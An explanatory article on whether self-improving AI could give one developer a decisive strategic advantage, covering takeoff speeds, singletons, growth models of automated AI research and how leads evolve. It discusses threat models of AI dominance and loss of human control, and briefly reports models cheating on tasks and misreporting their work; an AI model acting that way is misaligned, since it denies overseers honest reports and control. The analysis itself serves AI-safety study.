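# Decisive strategic advantage from self-improving AI, and which developers safety effort should focus on

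## What a decisive strategic advantage is, and why it bears on safety spending

A decisive strategic advantage is enough superiority over all opposition to dominate the world. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term for what a single artificial intelligence (AI) project might gain if it built machines far beyond the human level well before anyone else did. If one company or government could pull that far ahead, its precautions and intentions would determine the outcome for everyone, so people with money or staff to devote to AI safety would have a reason to focus on that project first. Otherwise, they would need other reasons to single out the leaders.

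### From Good's machine to Bostrom's takeoff

The reasoning goes back to a passage by the statistician I. J. Good in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good imagined a machine that outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, and people would soon fall far behind. He called this process an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, he wrote, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge reproduced the passage, including the condition about control, in his essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*.

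That date has passed, but the reasoning does not depend on it. Writers now use "recursive self-improvement" for AI systems helping to build better AI systems, which in turn help to build better ones. People may do much of the work in that loop, or none of it, as in Good's version. An intelligence explosion now means an AI-driven acceleration that packs years of AI progress into months or less. Good gave no length of time in the passage, and he compared machines with people but did not compare rival developers.

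Bostrom (2014) discusses both matters in *Superintelligence*. He defines "takeoff" as the period from when a machine roughly matches an ordinary adult with access to the information and tools of 2014 to when a machine vastly exceeds humanity's combined intellect. A crossover may occur during this period, after which the system's own work drives most of its further improvement. Bostrom classifies takeoffs by how long they last.

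| Takeoff | Time span | What people could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | Minutes, hours or days | Little beyond what they had prepared beforehand |
| Moderate | Months or years | Apply existing systems and institutions, with no time to build new ones |
| Slow | Decades or centuries | Try several approaches in turn, train experts, negotiate treaties and enforce them |

The boundaries are loose (a chapter later Bostrom counts a takeoff of weeks as fast), and "moderate" sounds too mild for a class that includes a takeoff of eighteen months. The length of a takeoff matters for the timing of safety work. In a fast takeoff, people would have only the preparations already in place, whereas in a slow one Bostrom expects better solutions to make most early preparations obsolete.

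He judged a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one, mainly because he expected feedback after the crossover. He treats the speed of improvement as design effort divided by the difficulty of improving the system, and after the crossover that effort grows as the system improves. He conceded that history offers no precedent, since the Industrial Revolution took decades to centuries and the Agricultural Revolution took longer. If the takeoff is short, the leading project could finish before its nearest rival has begun.

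### What counts as decisive

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as enough technological and other superiority to achieve complete world domination. Under a definition closer to game theory, one side has a decisive advantage when it has an effective answer to everything its opponents could do. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), a survey of expert opinion, describes it as the ability to neutralise any adversary quickly while losing little or nothing itself.

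The American nuclear monopoly fits some of these definitions better than others. From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only state with atomic bombs. Bostrom thinks it may have had, or been in a position to reach, a decisive military advantage, because it could have enlarged its arsenal and struck the industry of any country that started a nuclear programme. It is much less clear that it could have countered every Soviet move. A reader raised this doubt in the discussion of *Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014), a post in an online reading group on Bostrom's book. He pointed out that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing a large part of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few cities might have spurred it to overrun the rest of Europe. If the advantage has to be usable without great sacrifice, the United States plainly lacked it. Bostrom himself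 considers the toll of conquest by nuclear war almost unthinkable, even during the monopoly.

How much advantage a technology gives depends on when it is developed and what rivals have. A small stock of atomic bombs gave the United States a great advantage in 1946 because no other state had any. The same stock would give a state much less advantage now, when several others have larger arsenals and the missiles to deliver them. Pablo's *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's online reference pages, makes the general point that a technology good enough for world domination in the year 1000 might not be good enough today. Similarly, an AI system that would overwhelm today's armed forces might achieve much less against rivals who had spent two years preparing for it with slightly weaker AI of their own.

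High capability also differs from strategic advantage. Grace notes that AI systems could together outperform all of humanity without making anyone dominant, if many separate parties controlled the copies. Control of new technologies is usually spread across many parties in this way.

### From advantage to singleton

If the holder of a decisive advantage uses it, the result could be a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top that can prevent threats to its own supremacy. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, keeps the term deliberately broad. It covers a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, and a superintelligent machine that enforces a few background rules and otherwise leaves people alone. Even a moral code could count, if everyone followed it and enforced it on everyone else.

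All of these could solve global coordination problems, such as Bostrom's example of dangerous arms races. But nothing outside a bad singleton could correct it, because it would have no neighbours. A badly governed state today loses people to emigration and falls behind its competitors, and reformers can use its neighbours as a model. Bostrom thinks a singleton with good enough surveillance might last indefinitely.

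The nuclear monopoly is again the closest historical case. Prominent intellectuals, including Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann, argued for launching or threatening a first strike. In 1946 the United States instead proposed the Baruch plan, under which an international agency would have controlled uranium mining and nuclear technology. Stalin rejected it, the Soviet Union built its own bomb, and no singleton formed.

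Bostrom offers several reasons why human organisations hold back in such a position. Conquest brings heavy losses, and most people are averse to risk or have moral objections. Plotters also have to fear each other. If sixty people out of a hundred can seize power and shut out the rest, thirty-five of the sixty can then do the same to the other twenty-five. He expects such restraints to weigh less on a superintelligent AI, and he expects a large enough technological lead to prevent most of the losses for anyone who holds it. This is a forecast, and the one near-case on record, in which the holder declined to press its advantage, is thin evidence against it.

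### The argument in six premises

The following argument is for directing safety effort first to the developers likely to win. "Lead" here means how many months one developer is ahead of another on the same path of progress.

1. Automated AI research speeds itself up.
2. A small lead then becomes a large one.
3. A large lead gives control over others.
4. The outcome for everyone depends on the winner's safety and intentions.
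5. Observers can identify the likely winners beforehand.
6. Safety effort at those developers makes a difference.

Therefore safety effort should go to those developers first.

Many people in the field already accept the first three premises, which form a chain that Amadori and colleagues call the "dominance doctrine": AI takes over AI research, the gap between leader and followers widens by itself, and the leader turns its better AI into better weapons. Adherents assume that the operators can keep the AI under control. Two other camps in the survey reject different parts of this view. The "extinction" camp expects much the same pace of progress but thinks humans will lose control of the result, so the safety of the winner's AI matters far more than the winner's intentions. The "replacement" camp expects AI to take over a large share of human work without giving any one actor the means to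 prevail over all the others, so it rejects the third premise, if not an earlier one. Amadori and colleagues add that many experts hedge between these positions.

Most of the premises are empirical, but some are much easier to test today than others. The claims about acceleration, growing leads and control over others are forecasts about a situation that has never occurred, so evidence for them must come from models, trends and historical comparison. The claims about predicting which developers will win and about making a difference concern organisations that already exist, and outsiders can check at least part of them now. The fourth premise is close to true by definition once somebody dominates the world, but whether the winner would use its power, and whether people or the AI itself would hold that power, are still factual questions.

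Even if all six premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow, because effort at the leading developers could make a difference and still do less good than the same effort spent on rules for every developer. The argument therefore needs a stronger sixth premise, that safety effort makes more difference at the likely winners than it would elsewhere.

Critics have challenged several of the argument's premises. In a guest contribution to Grace's post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano addressed the second and third. He argued that new technologies usually spread, and that a small group with better technology still does research more slowly than the rest of the world unless the technology makes up for the group's size. He estimated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he considered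 conceivable but unlikely. One reader replied that this bar was too high, since a project might only need to outmatch the world's armies, not its whole economy. By the same arithmetic, a project with a hundred billion dollars would need only a hundredfold rise. Christiano agreed with Bostrom that a very fast jump in capability could be decisive, especially if it took the world by surprise, and they disagree largely about how likely such a jump is.

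Bostrom's own book supports both views on whether the winning project can be identified in advance. He thought that someone who wanted only to follow the leading project might need to watch just the several best-resourced ones. But he would not rule out that a small team, or even a lone programmer, makes the last breakthrough, in which case donors would not know where to send their money.

If each of the six premises had an 80 per cent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance that all six are true would be about 26 per cent. A one-in-four chance that a single project decides everything could still justify a good deal of spending. Bostrom reasons similarly about activists. He suggests that they plan mainly for scenarios in which governments and other big players have not yet noticed what is coming, even if those are less probable, because a few people could change more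 in them. Grace answers that activists could also try to influence whether the big players notice.

### Safety investment, with one winner or with many developers

Safety investment is money, staff, computing power, outside scrutiny or political effort used to make AI development less likely to end in catastrophe. A developer can hire researchers to study whether its models behave as intended and set aside computing power for their experiments. A foundation can fund similar research at a university. Outside evaluators can test a model before release if the developer gives them access, and campaigners can press for legislation.

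Some of these are much easier to direct at particular developers than others. Staff, computing power and outside testing reach one developer at a time. A published method helps any developer that adopts it, and a law applies to every developer in its jurisdiction. The advice to start with the leaders is therefore mostly about staff, computing power and outside testing at frontier developers, the organisations that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day.

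How good that advice is depends on which of two futures happens. In the single-winner case, one developer gains a decisive strategic advantage, and its conduct alone decides the outcome. In the many-developer case, several developers stay close in capability, so a failure at any of them can cause the harm.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that in the single-winner case whichever developer wins has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Safety work that halves the winner's risk also halves the world's, to 2.5 per cent. Work at any other developer achieves nothing unless the winner uses the results. But funders have to choose a developer before they know who will win. If their choice has a 40 per cent chance of winning, the expected risk falls only from 5 to 4 per cent.

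If *n* developers stay level and each has an independent chance *p* of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With five developers at 5 per cent each, this is about 23 per cent. Halving the risk at one developer lowers the total to about 21 per cent, while cutting the risk at all five by one percentage point lowers it to about 18 per cent. In this example, a modest rule that reaches everyone reduces the total risk more than a large improvement at one company. Real developers copy one another's methods, so their failures would not be independent, and a shared flaw or a shared fix would change these totals.

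The two futures can also happen in sequence. Several developers may stay close together for years before one of them automates its research and gets far ahead, and any of them could cause the harm during those years.

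## How quickly automated AI research could speed itself up

The argument for starting with the likely winners depends on automated AI research speeding itself up. That might not happen even if AI systems become excellent researchers, because each improvement could be harder to find than the last. Economists have a standard equation for how progress depends on growing research effort and increasingly hard problems, and several groups have recently applied it to AI. Whether progress accelerates or fades depends mostly on one ratio in that equation, and the existing data aren't enough to tell whether that ratio is above or below the threshold for acceleration.

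### From Bostrom's ratio to the growth equation

Bostrom calls the two parts of his ratio, design effort and difficulty, "optimisation power" and "recalcitrance". After the crossover, optimisation power rises roughly in proportion to the system's intelligence, *I*. If recalcitrance stays constant, d*I*/d*t* is proportional to *I*, and intelligence grows exponentially, by the same percentage every year. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* works through a case in which recalcitrance also rises in proportion to *I*. The two effects cancel, so intelligence grows by the same absolute amount every year instead of accelerating. If recalcitrance falls as the system improves, the percentage growth rate itself rises over time.

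The current version of this reasoning borrows from the economics of innovation. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use the following equation. (Their co-authors include senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies trying to automate this research.)

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

Here *A* is software quality, meaning how much AI capability or AI labour a fixed stock of computing hardware yields, and *E* is effective research labour, human or artificial. The exponent λ describes how the rate of discovery changes when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling research labour doubles the rate. If λ is below 1, the rate less than doubles because researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β describes how much harder new ideas become to find as the software improves.

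While people do the research, *E* grows only as fast as companies can hire. After full automation the researchers are themselves software, running on a fixed stock of chips. If that software becomes twice as efficient to run, the same chips can run twice as many researchers, so *E* is proportional to *A*. Other improvements make each artificial researcher more capable, without adding more of them. Chan and colleagues assume that effective labour rises in proportion to *A* in that case too, though they call the assumption potentially questionable. Putting *kA* in place of *E*, and writing *c* for the constant that results, gives

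d*A*/d*t* = *c* × *A*^(1+λ−β)

and dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate, *c* × *A*^(λ−β).

If λ is larger than β, this growth rate rises as *A* rises, so each improvement makes the next one come sooner. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research effort, *r*, so progress accelerates only if *r* is above 1. If *r* is exactly 1, software quality grows at a constant percentage rate. If it is below 1, progress slows even though AI does all the research, because the extra labour from each improvement does not make up for the harder problems that remain.

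People estimate the ratio *r* from historical growth rates. When research labour and software quality both grow at steady rates, *r* equals the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of labour. For example, if the number of researchers in a field doubles every two years and the quality of its software doubles every year, *r* is 2.

### A tenfold speed-up in 17 months

Chan and colleagues work through an example with λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, which makes *r* about 1.4. The difference between the exponents is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes about 76 per cent as long. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone now take to double training efficiency. The growth rate rises tenfold after log₂(10)/0.39, or about 8.5, doublings of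 software quality. They round this up to nine, which take about 17 months in total. The table gives the intermediate steps.

| Doublings completed | Length of the latest doubling (months) | Months since full automation | Software quality | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2× | 1.3× |
| 3 | 2.6 | 10.6 | 8× | 2.3× |
| 5 | 1.5 | 14.1 | 32× | 3.9× |
| 7 | 0.9 | 16.1 | 128× | 6.6× |
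| 9 | 0.5 | 17.3 | 512× | 11.4× |

At ten times today's pace, a year's worth of software progress would take about five weeks. Most of the acceleration would come late. Ten months after full automation, the pace would have only slightly more than doubled, so outsiders might see nothing very unusual for most of the first year.

The equation becomes implausible if extended far enough. Each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took, so infinitely many would fit into about 19 months, and software quality would become infinite less than two months after the ninth doubling. Chan and colleagues accept that *r* must eventually fall below 1 as progress runs into computational and physical limits. Nobody knows how far away those limits are, and the equation can't be used to predict whether the acceleration would last for three doublings or thirty.

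The example also assumes that research starts at today's pace, with no jump at the moment of automation. Yet Chan and colleagues estimate that a frontier developer's hardware could run millions of AI researchers if expert-level systems need about as much computing power as current ones. OpenAI can generate around 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and models used about 500,000 tokens per research task with a time limit of one working day. That implies about 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million with a generous margin for error. Frontier companies now employ thousands of people, so a workforce of millions could raise the pace immediately, unless a shortage of something other than labour held it back.

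Speeding up software progress tenfold would also speed up AI progress as a whole by less than tenfold. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), estimates that each year better hardware has multiplied computing power per dollar by about 1.5, larger budgets have multiplied spending by 2.5, and better algorithms have multiplied efficiency by 3. Together these give about 11-fold growth a year in "effective compute", the amount of hardware that would do the same work without the better algorithms. Software accounts for a little under half of that growth (measured on a logarithmic scale). If software progress went ten times as fast while hardware and spending kept to their present trends, effective compute would grow about five times as fast as it does now, so one year would bring about five years of progress at the current rate.

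### How well anyone knows *r*

The exponents in the example are averages of estimates that Ho and Whitfill based on historical progress in three subfields of AI research, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. According to Chan and colleagues, Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of *r* range from 1.2 to 1.9, all above the threshold of 1. The 90 per cent intervals are much wider (0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21), and two of the three include values below 1, at which progress would fade.

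If β stays at 1.01 and *r* is 0.73, the bottom of one interval, each doubling takes about 21 per cent longer than the last, and nine doublings take about eight years. They take a little over three years if *r* is exactly 1, and 17 months in the worked example. Estimates made with the same method, on data from the same small field, are therefore compatible with both an intelligence explosion and a gradual slowdown.

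Earlier work reached similar results. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI automation, relies on a 2024 survey of methods by Ege Erdil and colleagues, who found returns of about 1.25 for software in areas such as computer vision and computer chess. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats this as inconclusive evidence for accelerating growth, and adds that the model attributes all progress to researchers' thinking, although experiments probably matter too.

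Leaving out computing power probably makes the estimate of *r* too high. The number of AI researchers grew over the same years in which their computing power grew enormously, so a calculation that counts only people attributes to them progress that computing power made possible. The λ of 1.40 in the worked example is suspicious for this reason. It would mean that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate of discovery by about 2.6, but in the growth model behind the equation, λ is at most 1 because researchers get in one another's way. Researchers might make one another that much more productive, but growth in computing power seems a more likely explanation.

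Other errors could make the estimates too low. Most cover only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, and leave out later training and the tools people build around a model. They also treat better researchers as equivalent to more researchers. But some problems may need one brilliant scientist and be unsolvable by any number of mediocre ones. If so, gains in capability are worth more than the equation implies.

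Some measurement problems could distort estimates of *r* in either direction. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the different authors who had published in a subfield, which misses people in neighbouring fields whose ideas those authors used. Existing estimates also measure how efficiently developers can train a model, whereas the size of an automated workforce depends more directly on how efficiently they can run one. Nobody knows whether research effort has similar returns for both.

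Even a precise historical value might not apply to an intelligence explosion, because economists have tested these models on growth rates of a few per cent a year and an explosion would involve far higher ones. Chan and colleagues cite Philip Trammell's *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D* (2026) for the concern that the models may fail when the amount of research labour is extremely large. A million researchers cannot finish a chain of ten discoveries in a day if each discovery depends on the one before, but the equation has no such limit and gives infinite progress for infinite labour.

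An experiment with AI agents provides some direct evidence of diminishing returns. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment, which was run by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. They found some improvements cheaply, but their performance levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. People cost much more at first, about $2,500 for each 1 per cent of extra speed, but their returns held up better. If agents quickly use up the easy ideas, running a million of them would achieve much less than the estimates of workforce size suggest. However, the experiment covered one narrow task, and better agents might find ideas that these could not.

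### Computing power for experiments

The equation accounts for diminishing returns through β, but it leaves out limits on computing power because it doesn't include experiments. AI researchers use a lot of computing power on experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest into experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model.

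How much a shortage of computing power would slow automated AI research depends on whether clever researchers can manage with fewer or smaller experiments. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson examines a formula in which labour and computing power can partly replace each other. A parameter ρ sets how easily they do so, and when it is negative, a shortage of one limits what the other can achieve. If ρ is −0.2, the two inputs have equal weight, and computing power is fixed, an unlimited supply of superhuman researchers would speed up software progress by a factor of at most 2⁵, or 32. A thousandfold increase in labour would speed it up about tenfold.

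Progress could not keep accelerating past this limit. But a thirtyfold speedup would fit a year of software progress into 12 days, so a bottleneck strong enough to rule out runaway growth could still allow an intelligence explosion, in the sense of years of progress within months.

The value of ρ is unknown. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to use changes in the relative prices of labour and computing power to estimate how well each can replace the other. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. The main uncertainty is whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. Chan and colleagues report that if they do, the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion. If researchers can learn what they need from small experiments,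 computing power limits progress much less. They can already extrapolate some results from very small models, though a technique that works on a small model may fail on a large one.

More efficient algorithms do not automatically solve the problem. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* reasonably argues that algorithmic improvements have reduced the compute experiments need and could continue to do so. But the same improvements also make the frontier model more powerful. If a useful experiment has to be a fixed fraction of the frontier model's size, halving the compute needed for both would not let a developer run more useful experiments.

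Some algorithms also help only at large scale. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that much past progress came from such algorithms, including the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the consequence with an extreme formula, in which capability equals min(*A*, *T*) × *T* and *T* is the computing power used for training. If *T* is 100, raising *A* from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising *A* further has no effect until the developer buys more chips. They also argue, however, that developers had good reason to look for algorithms that suit large scale because they were buying more chips every year, and that automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips would look for different ones.

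The stock of chips would soon grow too. The world's AI computing capacity now grows about 3.3-fold a year, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. At that rate, it would grow about fivefold during the 17 months of the worked example. More capable AI could also bring in more revenue to pay for more chips, although power supplies, finance and local opposition to data centres could slow construction.

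Data may also run short. Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028, the amount of text on the internet will grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, developers already get around this by having models attempt problems and learn from which attempts succeed. AI research is partly suited to that method because an agent can test a change and measure the result. Biology is much less suited to it because laboratory experiments are slow and expensive.

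### Tasks that resist automation

The worked example assumes that AI does all the research. If people still do even a small part, that part soon limits how fast research can go. Suppose people do a tenth of the work, and it can't be done in parallel with the rest. Making the other nine-tenths instantaneous would make research ten times faster, but better AI would not speed it up further until it could take over some of the work people still did.

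Cunningham and colleagues describe a version of this in the software itself. Suppose a system's efficiency depends on the total compute used by two algorithms, and AI can improve only one of them. If both use the same amount at first, perfecting that one can at most halve the total, which doubles efficiency. Progress would come in a "growth spurt" and then stop. Spurts seem likely to come first where results are easy to check, such as making a model cheaper to run, while the choice of a new architecture takes longer to verify. Some components are also already close to their limits. Code that uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity can at most become twice as fast.

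The acceleration could also produce only narrow gains. Better programming and mathematics might be enough to keep the research loop going without producing comparable gains in medicine, management or warfare. A developer could then have a much smaller advantage over the rest of the world than the rapid improvement in its software would suggest.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), by Davidson, Basil Halperin and colleagues, studies automation that spreads through both software and hardware research. Growth in one area feeds growth in the other, so several feedback loops that are each too weak to sustain acceleration alone can sustain it together. Chan and colleagues report that sufficiently fast automation in both areas could in principle trigger an explosion even if some tasks remain hard to automate. This doesn't establish that automation will be fast enough,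 and nobody has good data on which tasks will take longest to automate.

### Long training runs

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, but developers build AI systems in steps. Training a frontier model can take three months or more. By the third doubling in the worked example, software quality doubles in less time than that. A single training run would therefore have to produce more than one doubling, or the gains would have to come from changes that do not need a new run, such as further training of an existing model.

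Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines what these steps do to the mathematics. He calls the time needed to go round the feedback loop once the "generation time". Suppose it is fixed, and each round adds *A*² to a system that starts at 2. Its capability goes from 2 to 6, then 42, then 1,806. That is far faster than exponential growth, but it never becomes infinite, because only finitely many rounds fit into any period and each adds a finite amount. In the continuous version, growth proportional to *A*² reaches infinity at a definite date. (Ord uses the letter *r* for the exponent 1+λ−β, and Chan and colleagues use it for λ/β, but both versions have their threshold at 1.)

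To reach infinity in finite time, the generation time has to shrink quickly towards zero. Ord's example comes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who imagined in 1985 that AI researchers would double the speed of the computers they ran on. If the first doubling takes two years, the faster researchers need one year for the second and six months for the third, and the infinite series ends after four years. Ord considers this very unlikely in reality because some stages of building an AI system will always take a minimum amount of time.

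He thinks the present exponential growth, which runs at human speed, could plausibly accelerate as AI takes over the work and the generation time falls. Once the generation time can fall no further, growth would settle at a much faster exponential rate, then level off as the system approaches some ceiling.

Ord does not find this reassuring, because even if automation only made AI research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, the world would get a decade of AI progress every year. A decisive advantage therefore would not require the curve of progress to go vertical. The size and duration of the speed-up matter more, because they determine how much a developer could do with a given head start.

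### How much of the research AI does now

Most of the available measurements are self-reported by AI companies. The table lists figures collected by Chan et al. and Cunningham et al.

| Measure | Who measured it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of approved code at Anthropic | Anthropic | From low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026 |
| Share of Anthropic's AI research and development that AI completes with only high-level supervision | Anthropic | From 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August 2026 |
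| Code merged per engineer per day at Anthropic | Anthropic | Roughly 8 times as many lines in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 |
| How often Claude beats a human researcher at research decisions | Anthropic | 50% for models released in 2025, 64% for Mythos Preview in April 2026 |
| Share of OpenAI's research computing power spent on running coding models | OpenAI | 100 times as large after six months, as reported in July 2026 |
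| Anthropic staff's estimates of how much Claude multiplies their productivity | Anthropic | About 4 times |
| Technical workers' estimates of how much AI multiplies their productivity | METR | 1.4 to 2 times |

These large, rapid changes make it hard to argue that AI contributes little to its own development, but they are poor measures of the speed of progress. Lines of code have risen much more than anyone's estimate of productivity, as we would expect if AI makes code easier to write and some of that code is unnecessary. Workers can also misjudge their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

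Anthropic's 26 per cent automation may speed up research only modestly. If the automated work had previously taken up 26 per cent of researchers' time and now took none, they could do about 35 per cent more research. In this simple calculation, most of the acceleration comes near full automation. At 90 per cent, researchers could do ten times as much as before, and at 99 per cent a hundred times, provided nothing else ran short. The trend therefore matters more than the current level, and a rise from 1 to 26 per cent in five months is steep.

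AI systems also still fail at parts of AI research. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 cannot complete some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. Models sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misreport what they have done, so people have to check their work. However, the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a human expert, has doubled about every three months since 2024. Chan and colleagues tentatively extrapolate that, if this continued, AI would manage research projects of several months by mid-2028, but success on test tasks has not always carried over to real work.

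### Whether the loop sustains itself yet

Cunningham and colleagues tried to combine such figures into a test of whether AI progress is already accelerating by itself. They define a "self-sustaining acceleration" as one in which AI systems can keep speeding up progress without growth in human staff, computing power or other outside inputs. This requires the product of three quantities to exceed 1: the returns to research, the increase in research effort that comes from more capable AI, and the increase in capability that comes from more efficient algorithms.

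They set the returns to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both been roughly tripling every year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Each doubling of algorithmic efficiency appears to add about 4.5 points to the score. The loop then sustains itself if each extra point raises research effort by at least 15 per cent, because the 4.5 points gained from each doubling of efficiency would then double research effort.

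The estimate comes from comparing two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. If Anthropic's staff are now four times as productive, productivity has risen by about 9 per cent per point. Each doubling of efficiency would then raise research effort by about half. To reach the threshold, productivity would have had to rise nearly twelvefold over those 16 points.

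The size of this gap depends heavily on the calculation's inputs. Estimates of how fast algorithms improve vary widely, and Cunningham and colleagues list one of tenfold a year, by Anson Ho of the research organisation Epoch AI. If that replaced their threefold figure, with everything else unchanged, the returns to research would be about 2.1, the threshold would drop to about 7 per cent per point, and the loop would already be self-sustaining. Other corrections would put the loop further from sustaining itself. The productivity figure is probably inflated, and since labour is only one input to research, making workers four times as productive raises total research effort by less than four times. OpenAI's hundredfold increase in spending on coding models also suggests that research inputs have recently grown much faster than threefold, which would lower the returns.

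Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, who co-wrote the paper, call the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR and say they cannot rule out a substantial acceleration. The 9 per cent is also an average over more than a year. Newer models probably add more per point than older ones, so the current value may be closer to the threshold, as Chan and colleagues believe.

An acceleration might not be obvious when it starts. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a number, similar to an epidemic's reproduction number, that compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which progress becomes harder. When the number is above 1, small improvements compound from one development cycle to the next, even while overall progress still looks ordinary. Progress can also be fast when the number is below 1, if money and chips are driving it. Ord adds that measurements over a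 limited period cannot prove or rule out an explosion, because the returns may change later.

When METR surveyed forecasters in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong record in forecasting tournaments) gave 8 per cent. They answered before most of the increases in automation listed above. Better estimates would need information that only the developers have, which is why Chan and colleagues want governments to require reporting. For example, Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much of their research budgets developers spend on running AI systems as researchers, as opposed to paying people or running experiments.

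## Whether a small lead would grow or close

The second premise of the argument for starting with the likely winners is that a small lead becomes a large one. An intelligence explosion would not by itself make this happen. If rivals speed up at about the same time, several developers could reach highly capable AI within weeks of each other. Whether the lead grows depends largely on how much of its progress the leader makes alone rather than shares with everyone else.

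### Lags and takeoffs

Bostrom compares the length of the takeoff with how far the second project trails the first. If a takeoff lasts a week and the nearest rival is three months behind, the leader finishes long before the rival begins. To estimate typical lags, he looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union competed to develop. The second country trailed the first by about 49 months on the fission bomb, 36 on the fusion bomb, 4 on satellite launches, 1 on human spaceflight, 4 on intercontinental missiles and 60 on missiles with several separately aimed warheads.

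All these lags are longer than a takeoff of hours or days and much shorter than one of decades. Bostrom concluded that two projects would almost never go through a fast takeoff at the same time, but that several probably would if takeoff were slow. With a takeoff of moderate length, either could happen.

Projects whose takeoffs overlap may still finish far apart. In Bostrom's example, a project takes nine months to reach the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence. A rival that starts six months after the leader reaches the crossover in month 15, three months after the leader has finished. Bostrom compares the two projects to cyclists climbing a steep hill, where the distance between them grows once the first rider passes the top and speeds up on the way down.

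Six Cold War projects are a small sample, and all of them needed factories, test sites or launch pads. Bostrom thinks mathematical discoveries may resemble AI more closely, but secrecy can hide from outsiders at the time how far ahead someone is. British government cryptographers secretly knew two of the main ideas behind public-key cryptography in the early 1970s, and academics discovered them independently in 1976 and 1978.

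The lag and the length of the takeoff are also connected. Grace points out that before the crossover, most of the improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests the rest of the world is improving quickly too. A leader near the crossover would then probably have rivals near it as well.

Some more recent writers expect a lead of a few months to be enough. Amadori and colleagues quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks that in a rapid intelligence explosion "mere months" could separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* describes a more extreme case, in which China is six months ahead of the United States one evening and has fusion power, nanotechnology and starships the next morning. The essay is sceptical that this will happen with current methods, because computing power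 often limits them.

### One project against the rest of the world

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether a single project could outgrow everyone else. Yudkowsky thought it could, because a small group might find a design good enough to improve itself, and the system could then advance much faster than a world still relying on human researchers. Hanson expected progress to come from many modest innovations, made in different places and then sold or copied, so that the whole economy would speed up together.

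They disagreed partly about how much a single innovation can improve AI. According to Grace, Hanson described the debate as being about whether there are "architectural" innovations left to make, meaning innovations with very large effects. In his nine years as an AI researcher, he had never seen one reasonable architecture do hugely better than another. In his experience, getting many details right mattered more, and researchers mostly rediscovered variations on what others had found.

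The transformer is evidence for both sides. Its large gains at scale show that a single architectural choice can matter a lot. But Google researchers published it in 2017, and rivals built their own models on it. Yudkowsky's scenario requires an equally powerful innovation that its discoverer keeps secret.

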